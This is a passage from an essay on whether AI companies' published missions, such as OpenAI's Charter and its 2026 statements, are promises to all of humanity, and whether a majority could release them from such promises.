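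Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to the mission. It objects that the company's directors must put the mission first in decisions about safety and security but not in others, such as those about lobbying, and that the nonprofit has lost its right to govern AGI. Whether or not these criticisms are fair, the attorneys general decided not to object to a new way of pursuing the mission, and didn't release OpenAI from it.

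The restructuring shows that officials can treat a mission to benefit humanity as a charitable purpose and negotiate over it without consulting humanity. It is weaker evidence about what a company morally owes people. Latsonas notes that the law generally doesn't let a charity's intended beneficiaries sue over how it uses its money. But courts have a practical reason to refuse to hear claims from eight billion people, and a person can have a claim without being able to enforce it, as the person in a coma does. The restructuring is also weak evidence about AI companies that have never been charities.

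### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the original mission. He wanted up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). So although Musk sued as a donor, he sought money for the charitable purpose rather than a refund.

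OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had given the money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial reported that they also argued any trust "between Musk and OpenAI" had ended in September 2020, when he stopped contributing. This treats the supposed trust as a private matter between a donor and a recipient, which would be an odd way to treat a charitable purpose, since an almshouse is still for the poor after its benefactor stops giving.

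The court dismissed Musk's claims without deciding whether they had merit. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jury answered only the questions about the time limit, and that Musk said he would appeal. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the court would have had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust before it could reach the merits. The dismissal therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI had a binding mission or, if it did, whether OpenAI kept to it. Even a victory for Musk might have shown only that a donor can hold a charity to the terms of a gift.

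### Who is wronged if the mission is betrayed

If an AI company excluded a poor country from its gains, the people there would probably feel that the company had wronged them, not just that it had managed a good cause badly. Their reaction is easy to explain on the distributive reading but harder to explain on the purpose reading.

A defender of the purpose reading can reply that people can have a claim to fair treatment under a scheme without having a claim that it should exist. The barn in Bishop's Cleeve is for all the inhabitants, whatever their sex, politics or religion. A villager turned away for being a socialist would be wronged, although she couldn't have insisted that the village have a hall. Likewise, the people of the poor country could complain that the company had excluded them from something meant for everyone.

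The harder case is when the company treats everyone equally badly. Suppose it drops its mission, harms nobody and keeps all the gains for its shareholders. On the purpose reading, it has failed in its duty, but a shepherd in Mongolia has no more reason to complain than a visiting Martian. That seems wrong if the company had spent years telling the world that the gains would be for everyone, because the shepherd, unlike the Martian, is one of the people they were meant for.

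The defender can answer that "for us" only identifies the shepherd as a beneficiary, like the sister who was meant to get £100. This is a fair answer if the company made its undertaking to donors or a government, or accepted money for a cause. It is much less convincing if the company addressed people like the shepherd and asked for their trust, because then they look like promisees.

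## What the AI companies' documents say

A company's exact wording matters a good deal in deciding whether it has asked people like the Mongolian shepherd to trust it or has only mentioned them. Some of the AI companies' clauses look like promises and others like hopes, and the same company has sometimes published both on one page. For each clause, we can ask who would benefit, who, if anyone, is owed something by the company, whether it could give the benefit to some people but not others, and whether it has made a commitment or only described an aim.

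### From "humanity as a whole" to "all of humanity"

OpenAI announced its existence on 11 December 2015. OpenAI (2015) wrote that its goal was to develop AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". It hoped to become an institution that could put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interests, and it aimed to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". These statements describe a plan, and OpenAI added that the outcome was uncertain. The firmest commitment in the announcement was that OpenAI would share any patents it obtained with the world.

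The phrase "as a whole" also allows for some people to lose out. A new railway can benefit a country as a whole even if it ruins the innkeepers on the old coach road. OpenAI could have achieved its 2015 goal even if some people gained nothing or ended up worse off.

One sentence of OpenAI's 2015 announcement has since changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text on the day of the announcement, when the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quotes the same words. On OpenAI's website the sentence now ends "as possible", under the original date. The edit removed a reason for OpenAI to withhold AI where distributing it would be dangerous, though it may only have been meant to tidy an awkward phrase.

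OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation, from December 2015, doesn't mention humanity. The nonprofit included it in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) it sent to California's registry of charities. The certificate gives the nonprofit the purpose of funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which "will benefit the public", and makes its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. If the nonprofit closed, its remaining assets would have to go to another charity or to a government for a public purpose. Much like the will that paid for the almshouses in Scarborough, the certificate has a purpose and possible beneficiaries but nobody who could demand a share. Under the bylaws, only the directors could vote on amending the certificate or dissolving the nonprofit.

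OpenAI amended the certificate in 2020 to make its purpose "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" (quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2025). The mission statement in OpenAI's tax filings changed in a similar way. The programmer Simon Willison compared the filings and found that in 2018 OpenAI cut a sentence about openly sharing its plans, and in 2020 it cut the words "as a whole". Fortune (2026) counts six changes in nine filings and reports that the 2025 form no longer mentioned safety. OpenAI said that it had "rephrased" its mission and still planned to pursue it mainly by trying to build safe AGI.

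For individuals, "all of humanity" is a stronger phrase than "humanity as a whole", because "all" rules out leaving people out. If AGI made most of the world rich and one country poorer, OpenAI could say that AGI had benefited humanity as a whole, but not all of humanity. OpenAI doesn't always use the stronger phrase. In its May 2025 letter to California's Attorney General, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had changed its structure so that breakthroughs would "benefit the most people possible". The letter also contains the phrase "all of humanity", so the company seems to treat the two as equivalent, but a company could benefit the most people possible and still miss a billion people it had no practical way to reach.

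Neither phrase identifies the promisee. Sam Altman came closer in 2017, in a remark that the open letter also quotes: "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole." Being accountable to someone is more like owing them something than benefiting them is. But the remark describes humanity both as "people" and "as a whole," and it expresses only what OpenAI wanted. Altman probably wasn't taking a position on who holds a claim.

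### The commitments in the Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the strongest language in any of these documents. OpenAI introduces it as principles that reflect a strategy, but in about a page it writes "we commit" three times and "we are committed" twice. People expect a company to revise its strategy, but not its commitments.

The word "commit" is weaker evidence of a promise than it seems, because companies also use it for budgets. For example, the OpenAI Foundation describes an "initial $25 billion commitment" to two programmes, which might mean a promise to spend the money or just a decision to set it aside. The content and precision of a commitment are better evidence.

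OpenAI says it will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to make sure that AGI benefits humanity. So a person who gained from a rival's AGI might have no complaint, even if OpenAI never gave them anything. Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that the company sometimes describes its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity whoever builds it.

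OpenAI also commits to using any influence it gains over the deployment of AGI to ensure that AGI serves "the benefit of all". This duty depends on how much influence OpenAI has, so it required very little when OpenAI was a small laboratory in 2018 and requires a lot now that it is one of the world's leading AI companies. OpenAI further undertakes not to enable uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The commitment on concentrating power is hard to divide among people, since a company can't prevent a dangerous concentration of power for the people of one town and allow it for everyone else.

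OpenAI's sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" is the most explicit statement in these documents of who would receive the duty. The wording suggests a single recipient, humanity, and so supports the collective reading. If OpenAI had meant to owe something to each person, it could have written "to every human being".

This wording is not strong evidence, because people often use a singular noun for the recipients of many separate duties. A trustee who says "my duty is to the family" may well owe duties to each of its members. The word "primary" also implies that OpenAI has other, lesser duties, and the next sentence is about conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. In context, the statement of duty looks partly like a warning to investors and staff that they come second.

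OpenAI gave investors a similar warning in the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract that governs a company in its investment structure. The agreement opens with a notice that the company may never make a profit, and that "The Company's duty to this mission" and the Charter's principles take precedence over any obligation to make one. A duty to a mission fits the purpose reading. Within five years, OpenAI had described what seems to be the same priority as a duty to humanity in a public document and as a duty to a mission in a legal one.

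The most precise commitment is OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. People could disagree about whether that condition had been met, but once it had, they could tell whether OpenAI had stopped competing.

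OpenAI's stated reason for committing to stop competing with a rival project and help it was its fear of a race that left no time for safety precautions. Such a race would endanger everyone, so the commitment seems to be owed to more people than the rival that would get the help. If the rival told OpenAI to keep competing, perhaps in return for a share of the profits, that would hardly release OpenAI from the commitment. OpenAI also can't limit the benefit of stopping to the people of one country, such as Chile.

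The Charter also qualifies OpenAI's commitment to "providing public goods". At the time, this included publishing most of its research, but OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less. OpenAI left itself room to change course here, which is some evidence that it meant the unqualified clauses more firmly. A sceptic could answer that companies don't qualify every line of a strategy.

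The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires the new for-profit company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles that the company will use to carry out its mission. Not for Private Gain reports that a lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The group adds that the Charter's commitment to stop competing doesn't legally bind the for-profit company, because it isn't in that company's certificate of incorporation. In September 2026 the group asked OpenAI to confirm that it still held to this commitment and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

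### What OpenAI published in 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new list of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the mission in the usual words but leaves out the sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) points out that the list also doesn't mention stepping aside for a safer project.

Much of the new document is about access. Altman writes of "giving everyone access to AI" and wants a future "where everyone can have an excellent life". Elsewhere the goal is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", which is weaker than giving it to everyone. Access is divisible, since a company can give it to one person and refuse it to another. It is also only a means of benefiting people. A woman who loses her job to an AI system and gets a free account with that system has access, but she may well be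 worse off.

The last principle is adaptability. OpenAI must be "prepared to update our positions as we learn more", and Altman promises that it will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. His example is a period when OpenAI might have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand the risks of AI. In practice that could mean giving some people less access to keep everyone safer, so OpenAI already accepts that the two benefits can conflict.

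If the Charter contains promises, leaving them out of a later document doesn't release OpenAI from them. A promisor also can't add a right to change the terms years after making the promise. The April document would matter more if the Charter contained only what Molina calls commitments, which their maker can end by saying so. Even then, OpenAI would have to say it was ending them, and it has kept the Charter on its website instead.

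The reservation affects anyone who began trusting OpenAI after April 2026, because they could have read it. But the reservation covers the company's positions and operating principles, and Altman does not list the mission among the things that might change. The natural reading is that it lets OpenAI change how it tries to benefit all of humanity, but not stop trying.

Two documents from June are more specific about access. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) describes itself as "committed to making our technology freely and safely accessible". It adds that its user base reflects that commitment, with as many women as men and more users who earn under $100,000 than over it. These figures are good evidence that a company is pursuing broad access as a public purpose. But the company could not use them to answer a person who had been promised access and didn't have it, just as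 the firm whose dam stands above the village could not answer an unpaid resident by pointing out that it had paid men and women equally.

In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) describe OpenAI's "first commitment" as building AI "in service of humanity". One of the goals they list is to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". This is the most distributive phrase OpenAI has published. Each person would get their own AGI, as each villager gets $10, and OpenAI could in principle supply 60 people and refuse 40. But they introduce the list with "Currently at OpenAI we have three main goals", and a company can drop a current goal. Under another goal, they write that everyone "should have an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates, which falls well short of promising anyone a share.

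OpenAI is most specific about what each person would get when it describes goals, while its language of commitment leaves those benefits vague. This may be deliberate, or it may just come from writing enthusiastically about the future.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, is mainly about safety and power. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, write, "We must preserve individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future." Each person has their own agency, so a company could respect one person's and override another's. But nobody has a separate share of humanity's control over its future that a company could deliver to them alone.

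Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the two also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up this control. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes two principles that the statement then proposes: there "should be evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and going beyond each threshold "should require" developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards. Constantin notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit would be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

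That complaint is fair about the two principles, which are proposals for the whole industry, but less fair about the sentence on never building superintelligence. If OpenAI built a system that took control away from humanity, it would plainly have broken its word. OpenAI also told readers that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which suggests that it will sometimes accept such a disadvantage for the sake of caution.

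If the other companies made the same commitment, they might make it to one another. Each could then complain if another broke it, as states can under a treaty. However, they might also agree to release one another, and few people would want them to have that power over humanity's control of its future.

### Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said less about benefiting "all" of humanity. According to Willison (2026), who looked at copies of its certificates of incorporation, the 2021 version gave the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, replaced this phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity". The newer phrase includes people not yet born. Neither phrase rules out losses for some people alive now.

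Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors also have to consider interests other than its purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the board as having latitude to weigh the purpose against stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic has also written that it was "created to balance commercial success with generating social and public good".

A promisor doesn't usually have this latitude. Someone who owes a friend £100 can't refuse to pay because he has weighed the debt against his own financial interests. Anthropic's corporate purpose is therefore better evidence of a public purpose that the company must take seriously than of a promise to anyone. OpenAI's for-profit company has the same legal form. OpenAI says it must advance its mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders, although on safety and security its directors may consider only the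 mission. The Charter is the main reason OpenAI looks more like a promisor than Anthropic does.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, uses the company's phrase "humanist superintelligence" to mean advanced AI that will "work for, in service of, people and humanity", as quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. He names both people and humanity, which leaves unclear whether the AI would serve each person or humanity as one body. The phrase also describes a kind of AI without specifying who would get to use it.

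Google DeepMind has described its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. This is a statement of purpose that does not include the word "all" or identify anyone to whom a duty is owed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that Meta's vision was to bring personal superintelligence to everyone. A company could provide this to each person individually, as with OpenAI's personal AGI, but both are ambitions. OpenAI's Charter is much better evidence for the view that AI companies have promised everyone something than these three companies' slogans are.

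### The clauses side by side

In this table, "partly" means that a company could withhold some benefits, but not others, from particular people. The third column lists a duty's recipient only where the company names one.

| Clause | Who would benefit | To whom the company owes it | Divisible? | Commitment or aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 announcement: "benefit humanity as a whole" | Humanity overall | Not stated | Partly | Aim |
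| OpenAI, 2015 certificate: technology "will benefit the public" | The public | Not stated | Partly | Legal purpose |
| OpenAI, 2018 Charter: AGI "used for the benefit of all" | Everyone | Not stated | Partly | Commitment, as far as its influence extends |
| The same: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | Humanity | Humanity | Depends on what the duty requires | Statement that a duty exists |
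| The same: stop competing with a safer project | Everyone, through greater safety | Not stated | No | Commitment, on a condition |
| The same: do the research needed to make AGI safe | Everyone, by implication | Not stated | No | Commitment |
| Altman, April 2026: "giving everyone access to AI" | Everyone | Not stated | Yes | Principle, open to revision |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026: AI "in service of humanity" | Humanity | Not stated | Partly | Commitment, in general terms |
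| The same: "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" | Each person | Not stated | Yes | Current goal |
| OpenAI, November 2026: preserve "humanity's control over its own future" | Humanity | Not stated | No | Commitment, with details left open |
| Anthropic, certificate: "the long-term benefit of humanity" | Humanity, including future people | Not stated | Partly | Legal purpose, which directors may balance against others |
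| Microsoft: AI that serves "people and humanity" | People and humanity | Not stated | Partly | Aim |
| Google DeepMind: build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Humanity | Not stated | Partly | Aim |
| Meta: personal superintelligence for everyone | Each person | Not stated | Yes | Aim |

The third column is nearly empty because the companies have written a lot about who will benefit but almost nothing about who could complain if they broke their promises. Without knowing who could complain, readers can't tell who could release the companies from those promises.

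### What the wording supports

The words "all", "everyone" and "everyone on Earth" give the distributive reading some support, as does their publication for anyone to read. But these words describe who would benefit, and publishing them is only modest evidence that the companies were making a promise to their readers, since companies also publish annual results without promising readers a profit.

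The fiduciary sentence is the best evidence for the collective reading, and the November statement about humanity's control adds a little. But OpenAI is not very careful with the word "humanity". In two short paragraphs, the Charter moves from "the benefit of all" to uses that "harm humanity", a duty "to humanity", and then "broad benefit". These changes are just as likely to be an attempt to avoid repetition as a sign of different meanings, since the Charter is a page of principles and not a contract, where lawyers would often presume that a change of words signals a change of meaning.

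The documents don't mention a claim that people share, so the joint reading has to rely on the nature of what was promised. Everyone would enjoy safety together, which fits a joint claim but doesn't require one. The purpose reading has its strongest support in the legal documents, which refer to dedicated property, public benefits and a duty to a mission. Even if lawyers chose this language to keep members of the public from suing, as a cynic might say, it shows what the company was legally willing to undertake, though not what it led people to expect.

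These readings conflict only if each document contains a single promise, and a document can contain several. In its prospectus, a university may promise every first-year student a room, repeat a promise to the city to keep the college gardens open, and state an ambition to cure cancer. A student can give up her own room, but she can't release the university from its promise to the city. The ambition isn't a promise, so nobody needs to release the university from it.

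If an AI company turned "a personal AGI", which is now a goal, into a promise, each person would have a good case for a claim of their own, which they could waive without affecting anyone else. A promise to avoid a reckless race doesn't divide into individual claims, and a company's duty to use its charitable property for the public is a duty to serve a purpose. If someone told OpenAI that she wanted nothing to do with its products, she would give up at most her claim to them, and OpenAI still wouldn't be free to endanger her.

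OpenAI could be read as making one promise, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, with everything else a method of keeping it. This reading is plausible for the April principles, which Altman presents as guides to the work. It is less plausible for the commitment to stop competing, which has its own trigger and which OpenAI could break even if AGI eventually turned out well for everyone. Even a single promise can have parts that work differently, as the reservoir firm's promise of money and safety does.

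### Reading doubtful words against their author

When the words of a contract have more than one reasonable meaning, courts often prefer the meaning that is worse for the party who wrote them. Lawyers call this rule *contra proferentem*. If an insurer's policy covers "flood" and it is unclear whether that includes a burst pipe, the insurer may have to pay. The insurer could have written more clearly, and the customer had no say in the wording. The second *Restatement of Contracts* and UNIDROIT's principles for commercial contracts both contain a version of the rule.

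Both reasons apply to AI companies. OpenAI took outside advice when it wrote the Charter, but it chose the words, and the shepherd had no part in them. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* also urged OpenAI to be clearer, by using its new company's certificate to set out what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit all of humanity. The article refers to OpenAI's "promise" to take the lead in developing AGI for the benefit of all, so at least some of the audience took the company to be promising something.

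The rule also has a moral version. William Paley, in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), held that a promisor must keep a promise in the sense they believed the promisee understood it. His example is the conqueror Temures, who promised a garrison that no blood would be shed if it surrendered, and then buried the soldiers alive. Temures kept the letter of his promise but still broke it. Under this rule, if an AI company knew that people would take "all of humanity" to include them, it couldn't say afterwards that it had meant humanity on average.

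But the rule only helps to choose between reasonable meanings of binding words, so it can't turn an aim into a promise, and calling something a current goal is not ambiguous. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the US Supreme Court treated the rule as a last resort for cases where a court can't work out what the parties meant. The rule also has less force where both sides shaped the text, as OpenAI and California's Attorney General presumably did with their agreement.

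It is also unclear which reading of "we owe it to humanity" is worst for a company. Giving each person a separate claim would expose it to billions of complaints, but no member of the public could waive a duty to pursue a public purpose. The rule does count against a company that picks whichever reading makes release easiest when it wants to be released, for example by announcing that "humanity" had always meant a majority of those who answer a poll.

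Reading generous promises strictly could lead companies to make weaker ones. If one company is held to the phrase "all of humanity", the next might promise to balance humanity's interests against several others, or might publish nothing. People would lose some encouraging language, but they would have a more accurate idea of what the company was willing to do for them, which would help them decide how closely a government should regulate it.

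The rule is most useful for deciding what the company has to deliver. "Benefits" could mean that AGI gives a person something good, or that it leaves them better off overall. On the first, weaker meaning, OpenAI would have benefited the woman who lost her job as soon as it gave her a free account. Hardly anyone told that AGI would benefit all of humanity would have taken it that way, and OpenAI could easily have written "offers something to" if it meant that.

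## Whether a majority can release a promise for everyone

Suppose 100 people each lend a colleague $10, and 60 of them later vote that he needn't pay anyone back. The 60 have given up their own money, but the other 40 can still ask for theirs. Now suppose instead that the same 100 people belong to a savings club that lent him $1,000, and the club's rules let a simple majority write off a loan. The same 60 votes cancel the whole debt, even though 40 members wanted the money back.

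The votes are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the rules the club's members accepted when they joined. Anyone who thinks a majority could release an AI company from a promise to all of humanity has to find something else that binds the minority as those rules do. In the village below the reservoir, it would have to make 60 people's agreement count as the agreement of the other 40.

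### Locke and Rousseau on the first agreement

John Locke argues in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a majority can bind the minority because the minority agreed to this when they joined the community. In his view, people are naturally free, and nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. But any number of people can agree to form a community, which makes them one body "wherein the majority have a right to act and conclude [bind] the rest".

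He has two arguments for letting the majority decide. One is that a single body has to move one way, and it naturally moves "whither the greater force carries it". The other is that, in practice, some members will always be ill or busy and the others will disagree, so a community that needed everyone's consent would fall apart the day it formed.

The comparison with force isn't very convincing, since a community could follow its oldest members or require a two-thirds vote. Locke himself allows the founders to agree on a number larger than a majority. The practical argument is good for governments, which have to respond to an invasion or a bad harvest, but it is much weaker for releasing promises. If the villagers can't agree to release the firm, the village survives and keeps its safe dam and $10 a year for each resident.

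Locke also says that people may form a community without asking their neighbours, because those who don't join keep the freedom they had before. So if the 60 villagers founded an association, its majority could bind its members but not the 40 who stayed out.

In "That We Must Always Go Back to a First Convention", a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau asks what could entitle a hundred people who want a master to vote on behalf of ten who don't. He answers that everyone must have agreed earlier to go by majority vote, so majority rule "presupposes unanimity, on one occasion at least".

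In a later chapter, *Voting*, he adds that people who oppose the founding agreement don't prevent the others from making it, but remain outside it as "foreigners among citizens". Once the state exists, anyone who lives there counts as having consented. Humanity has never made a founding agreement, and living on Earth can't count as consent, because nobody can leave to avoid a vote.

Rousseau also tries to explain why citizens who lose a vote are still free. He thinks that when they vote on a law, they give an opinion about whether it fits the general will, which is what they all want as citizens, and that those who lose were mistaken about this. This may be a reasonable view of a vote on a new road, but a villager who refuses to release the firm needn't be giving an opinion about the good of the village. She may accept that the village would be better off without the dam and still want what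 the firm promised her. Even if her neighbours convinced her that she was wrong about the village, this wouldn't show that she had agreed to release the firm.

He ends with two rules of thumb. The graver the question, the closer the vote should come to unanimity, and the more urgent it is, the smaller the majority can be. These rules could conflict if an AI company says its request is both grave and urgent. But urgency is a poor reason to make release easy, because if a real emergency justifies breaking the promise, the company can do so without a release and make amends afterwards.

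### What it costs to be outvoted

In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued that taxes and spending can be justified only if everyone approves them. The American economist James Buchanan found this persuasive and translated Wicksell's essay, but he and Gordon Tullock concluded that strict unanimity was unworkable, according to Econlib's *James M. Buchanan*. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they ask which rule a sensible person would choose instead.

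They divide the costs of any collective decision into two parts. *External costs* are those a person expects to bear because of what others do, such as outvoting them. *Decision-making costs* are the time and trouble of taking part. Suppose a group has N members, and K of them must agree before it acts. The external cost C(K) falls to zero when K = N, because then nobody can be outvoted. The decision-making cost D(K) rises with K, and rises quickly in a large group. A sensible member wants the K that minimizes C(K) + D(K).

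Suppose a villager estimates her costs over several years of village decisions as follows:

| Votes needed out of 100 | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | $40 | $5 | $45 |
| 67 | $20 | $10 | $30 |
| 100 | $0 | $90 | $90 |

She would choose a two-thirds rule. But if she could lose the dam by losing a vote, the $20 might become $2,000, and she would choose unanimity. This gives a clearer reason for Rousseau's rule about grave questions.

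In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that the time and effort of reaching a decision are the only good reason to accept less than unanimity. If bargaining took no time or effort, those who gained from a change could pay those who lost until everyone agreed. The reservoir firm would save $50,000 by abandoning the dam, so it could share up to that amount among the villagers. If no division of the money would satisfy them all, abandoning the dam would fail the test even if bargaining were effortless.

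A company could reply that bargaining takes time and effort, and with 8.3 billion people it is indeed hopeless. But that alone doesn't justify letting a majority decide. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter, points out that dictatorship is the decision rule that takes the least effort. If the company's only argument is that asking everyone is too hard, that is an equally good reason to let its chief executive decide.

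The strongest part of Buchanan and Tullock's case is that people who choose a rule for many future decisions don't know which votes they will win, so all of them might agree to a rule under which each will sometimes lose. The villagers could have agreed to such a rule before the firm asked for its release. Now that it has asked, the 40 know what they would lose under a simple majority rule and have little reason to accept one. The argument explains why the villagers might have been wise to adopt a majority rule, but it doesn't show that they did.

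### Equal votes and an overcrowded lifeboat

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's defense of majority decision depends less on an earlier agreement. *Democracy and Disagreement* (Eisgruber 2002) quotes him as saying that giving votes equal weight is "a way of respecting persons". On this view, when people disagree about something they must decide together, each person's opinion should count equally.

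Waldron, in *A Majority in the Lifeboat* (2010), supports this with a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. For a choice between two options, simple majority voting is the only procedure that meets all of these conditions:

- *Decisiveness:* every possible set of votes produces a result, which may be a tie.
- *Neutrality:* the procedure treats the two options alike.
- *Equality:* it treats all the voters alike.
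- *Positive responsiveness:* if the vote is tied and one person switches sides, the side they join wins.

The theorem is correct, but neutrality is a strange condition to impose on a vote about releasing a promise, because the villagers already have a claim and would lose it if the promise were released. Waldron's *Five to Four* (2014) discusses a Nebraska rule that deliberately abandons neutrality by requiring five of the seven judges on the state's highest court to agree before it can strike down a statute as unconstitutional. The rule presumes that statutes are valid, and Waldron calls it by no means silly. A presumption that promises stay in force seems at least as reasonable, and requiring 75 or 100 votes for release would put it into practice.

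*Five to Four* also examines an argument from the Marquis de Condorcet that majorities tend to be right. If three jurors each have a 60 per cent chance of reaching the correct verdict, and judge independently, a majority of them will be correct with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

With more jurors, the probability rises further. This could be a reason to trust the villagers' majority about whether the dam is safe. But people have to release a promise themselves, and a reliable guess about whether they should is not a release. Tocqueville noted, as Waldron also mentions, that losers accept a vote more readily when they may win the next one. Winning a later vote could let them reopen a library, but not restore houses that a flood has destroyed.

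The lifeboat of Waldron's title comes from an objection by Ronald Dworkin. If a boat will sink unless one passenger goes overboard, it would be unfair to vote on who it should be, because the least popular passenger would drown. Drawing lots would be fairer. Waldron agrees, but replies that the passengers could still fairly decide the principle for choosing by majority vote. Some might want to draw lots, for example, while others might want to choose someone unlikely to survive anyway.

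A vote to release the reservoir firm would be uncomfortably close to picking the victims if the 60 lived up the hill and the 40 lived on the valley floor, because everyone would know who was going to drown. This is so even though the release would end everyone's claim at once, which makes it look like a vote on principle. A vote on releasing an AI company might be similar if people in some countries expected the profits and people in others expected the damage.

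Even where nobody is singled out, Waldron's argument assumes that the question is the community's to decide. If 100 villagers vote on who should have your coat, giving your vote the same weight as theirs shows you little respect. Waldron wouldn't endorse such a vote, and in *Waldron on Democracy* he warns defenders of democracy against "nonchalance" about what majority decisions do to individual rights. Equal respect is a good argument about how a group should decide once it has the right to decide, but it doesn't give 60 people the right to decide what someone owes the other 40.

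### People who never agreed to be outvoted

If the outvoted must have agreed to something earlier, a majority can release the promise only for those of them who did. Simmons argues in *Political Obligation and Authority* that very few people have given such agreement, even in democracies. Citizens seldom do anything that looks like a promise to obey their state, and the few occasions for an oath of allegiance often involve a threat of coercion.

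Locke thought people could consent without saying so. Justice Harvard's *Consenting Adults* explains that Locke used this idea to justify taxes passed by the representatives of a mere majority, since those who choose to live in a society tacitly consent to pay. Simmons replies that everyone has to live in some state, and many people have no good alternative to staying where they are. Voting doesn't show consent either, because people who don't vote have to obey the law just as much as those who do. A villager might also vote no just to stop the 60 from winning, without accepting that they had any right to decide.

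It also isn't enough that people *would* have agreed to release a promise. Simmons might have been glad to buy your property last year if he had known it was for sale, but he doesn't owe you the price. Even if an excellent survey showed that nearly everyone would release a company from its promise if asked, the company would still have to ask them.

Robert Paul Wolff took the demand for consent much further. He held that people have a basic duty to govern themselves, so only a direct democracy in which everyone approved every law could have authority over them. But making a promise also gives someone else a say over what you will do, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* reports the objection that Wolff would have to reject promises too. Even Simmons calls Wolff's argument a failed attempt. People can agree in advance to accept a majority's decision, just as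 they can make other promises, but most of them haven't.

Another argument for political authority is that people who benefit from their fellow citizens' sacrifices should make the same sacrifices themselves. This could be a good reason to pay taxes for a shared road. It doesn't apply well to the 40, who aren't benefiting from sacrifices by the 60, since the firm pays for the dam.

### Changing the law and forgiving a debt

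Suppose a parliament abolishes all debts more than 30 years old, and a friend owes you £100 from your student days. No court will now make him pay. But you haven't forgiven the debt, and he may well think he still ought to repay you.

A legislature can have the authority to make rules without having your power to waive what someone owes you. If you release a friend from a debt, you have no complaint against anyone, but if parliament cancels the debt, you can ask it for a justification and perhaps for compensation. Parliament's authority is also limited to its jurisdiction, whereas you could release a friend who lived anywhere.

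Legislatures sometimes change private promises for good reasons. The US Trust Indenture Act, which protects people who lend money to companies, has since 2022 contained an exception for changes made under a separate statute, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. That statute supplied a replacement interest rate for contracts tied to LIBOR, a benchmark that was about to disappear. Congress didn't ask each lender, but few would say it waived anyone's claim, because it was repairing contracts that would otherwise have stopped working.

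The legislature in an AI company's home country might change the company's legal duties by majority vote. Whether this would be legitimate depends on the government's authority. The company couldn't claim that people in other countries had released it from its promise, because they had no part in the vote.

### When bondholders outvote one another

Companies often make the same promise to thousands of people. When a company sells bonds, it promises to pay each buyer interest and to repay the loan on a fixed date. If the company gets into financial trouble, the bondholders may all do better by accepting less, but each would prefer to be paid in full while the others accept less.

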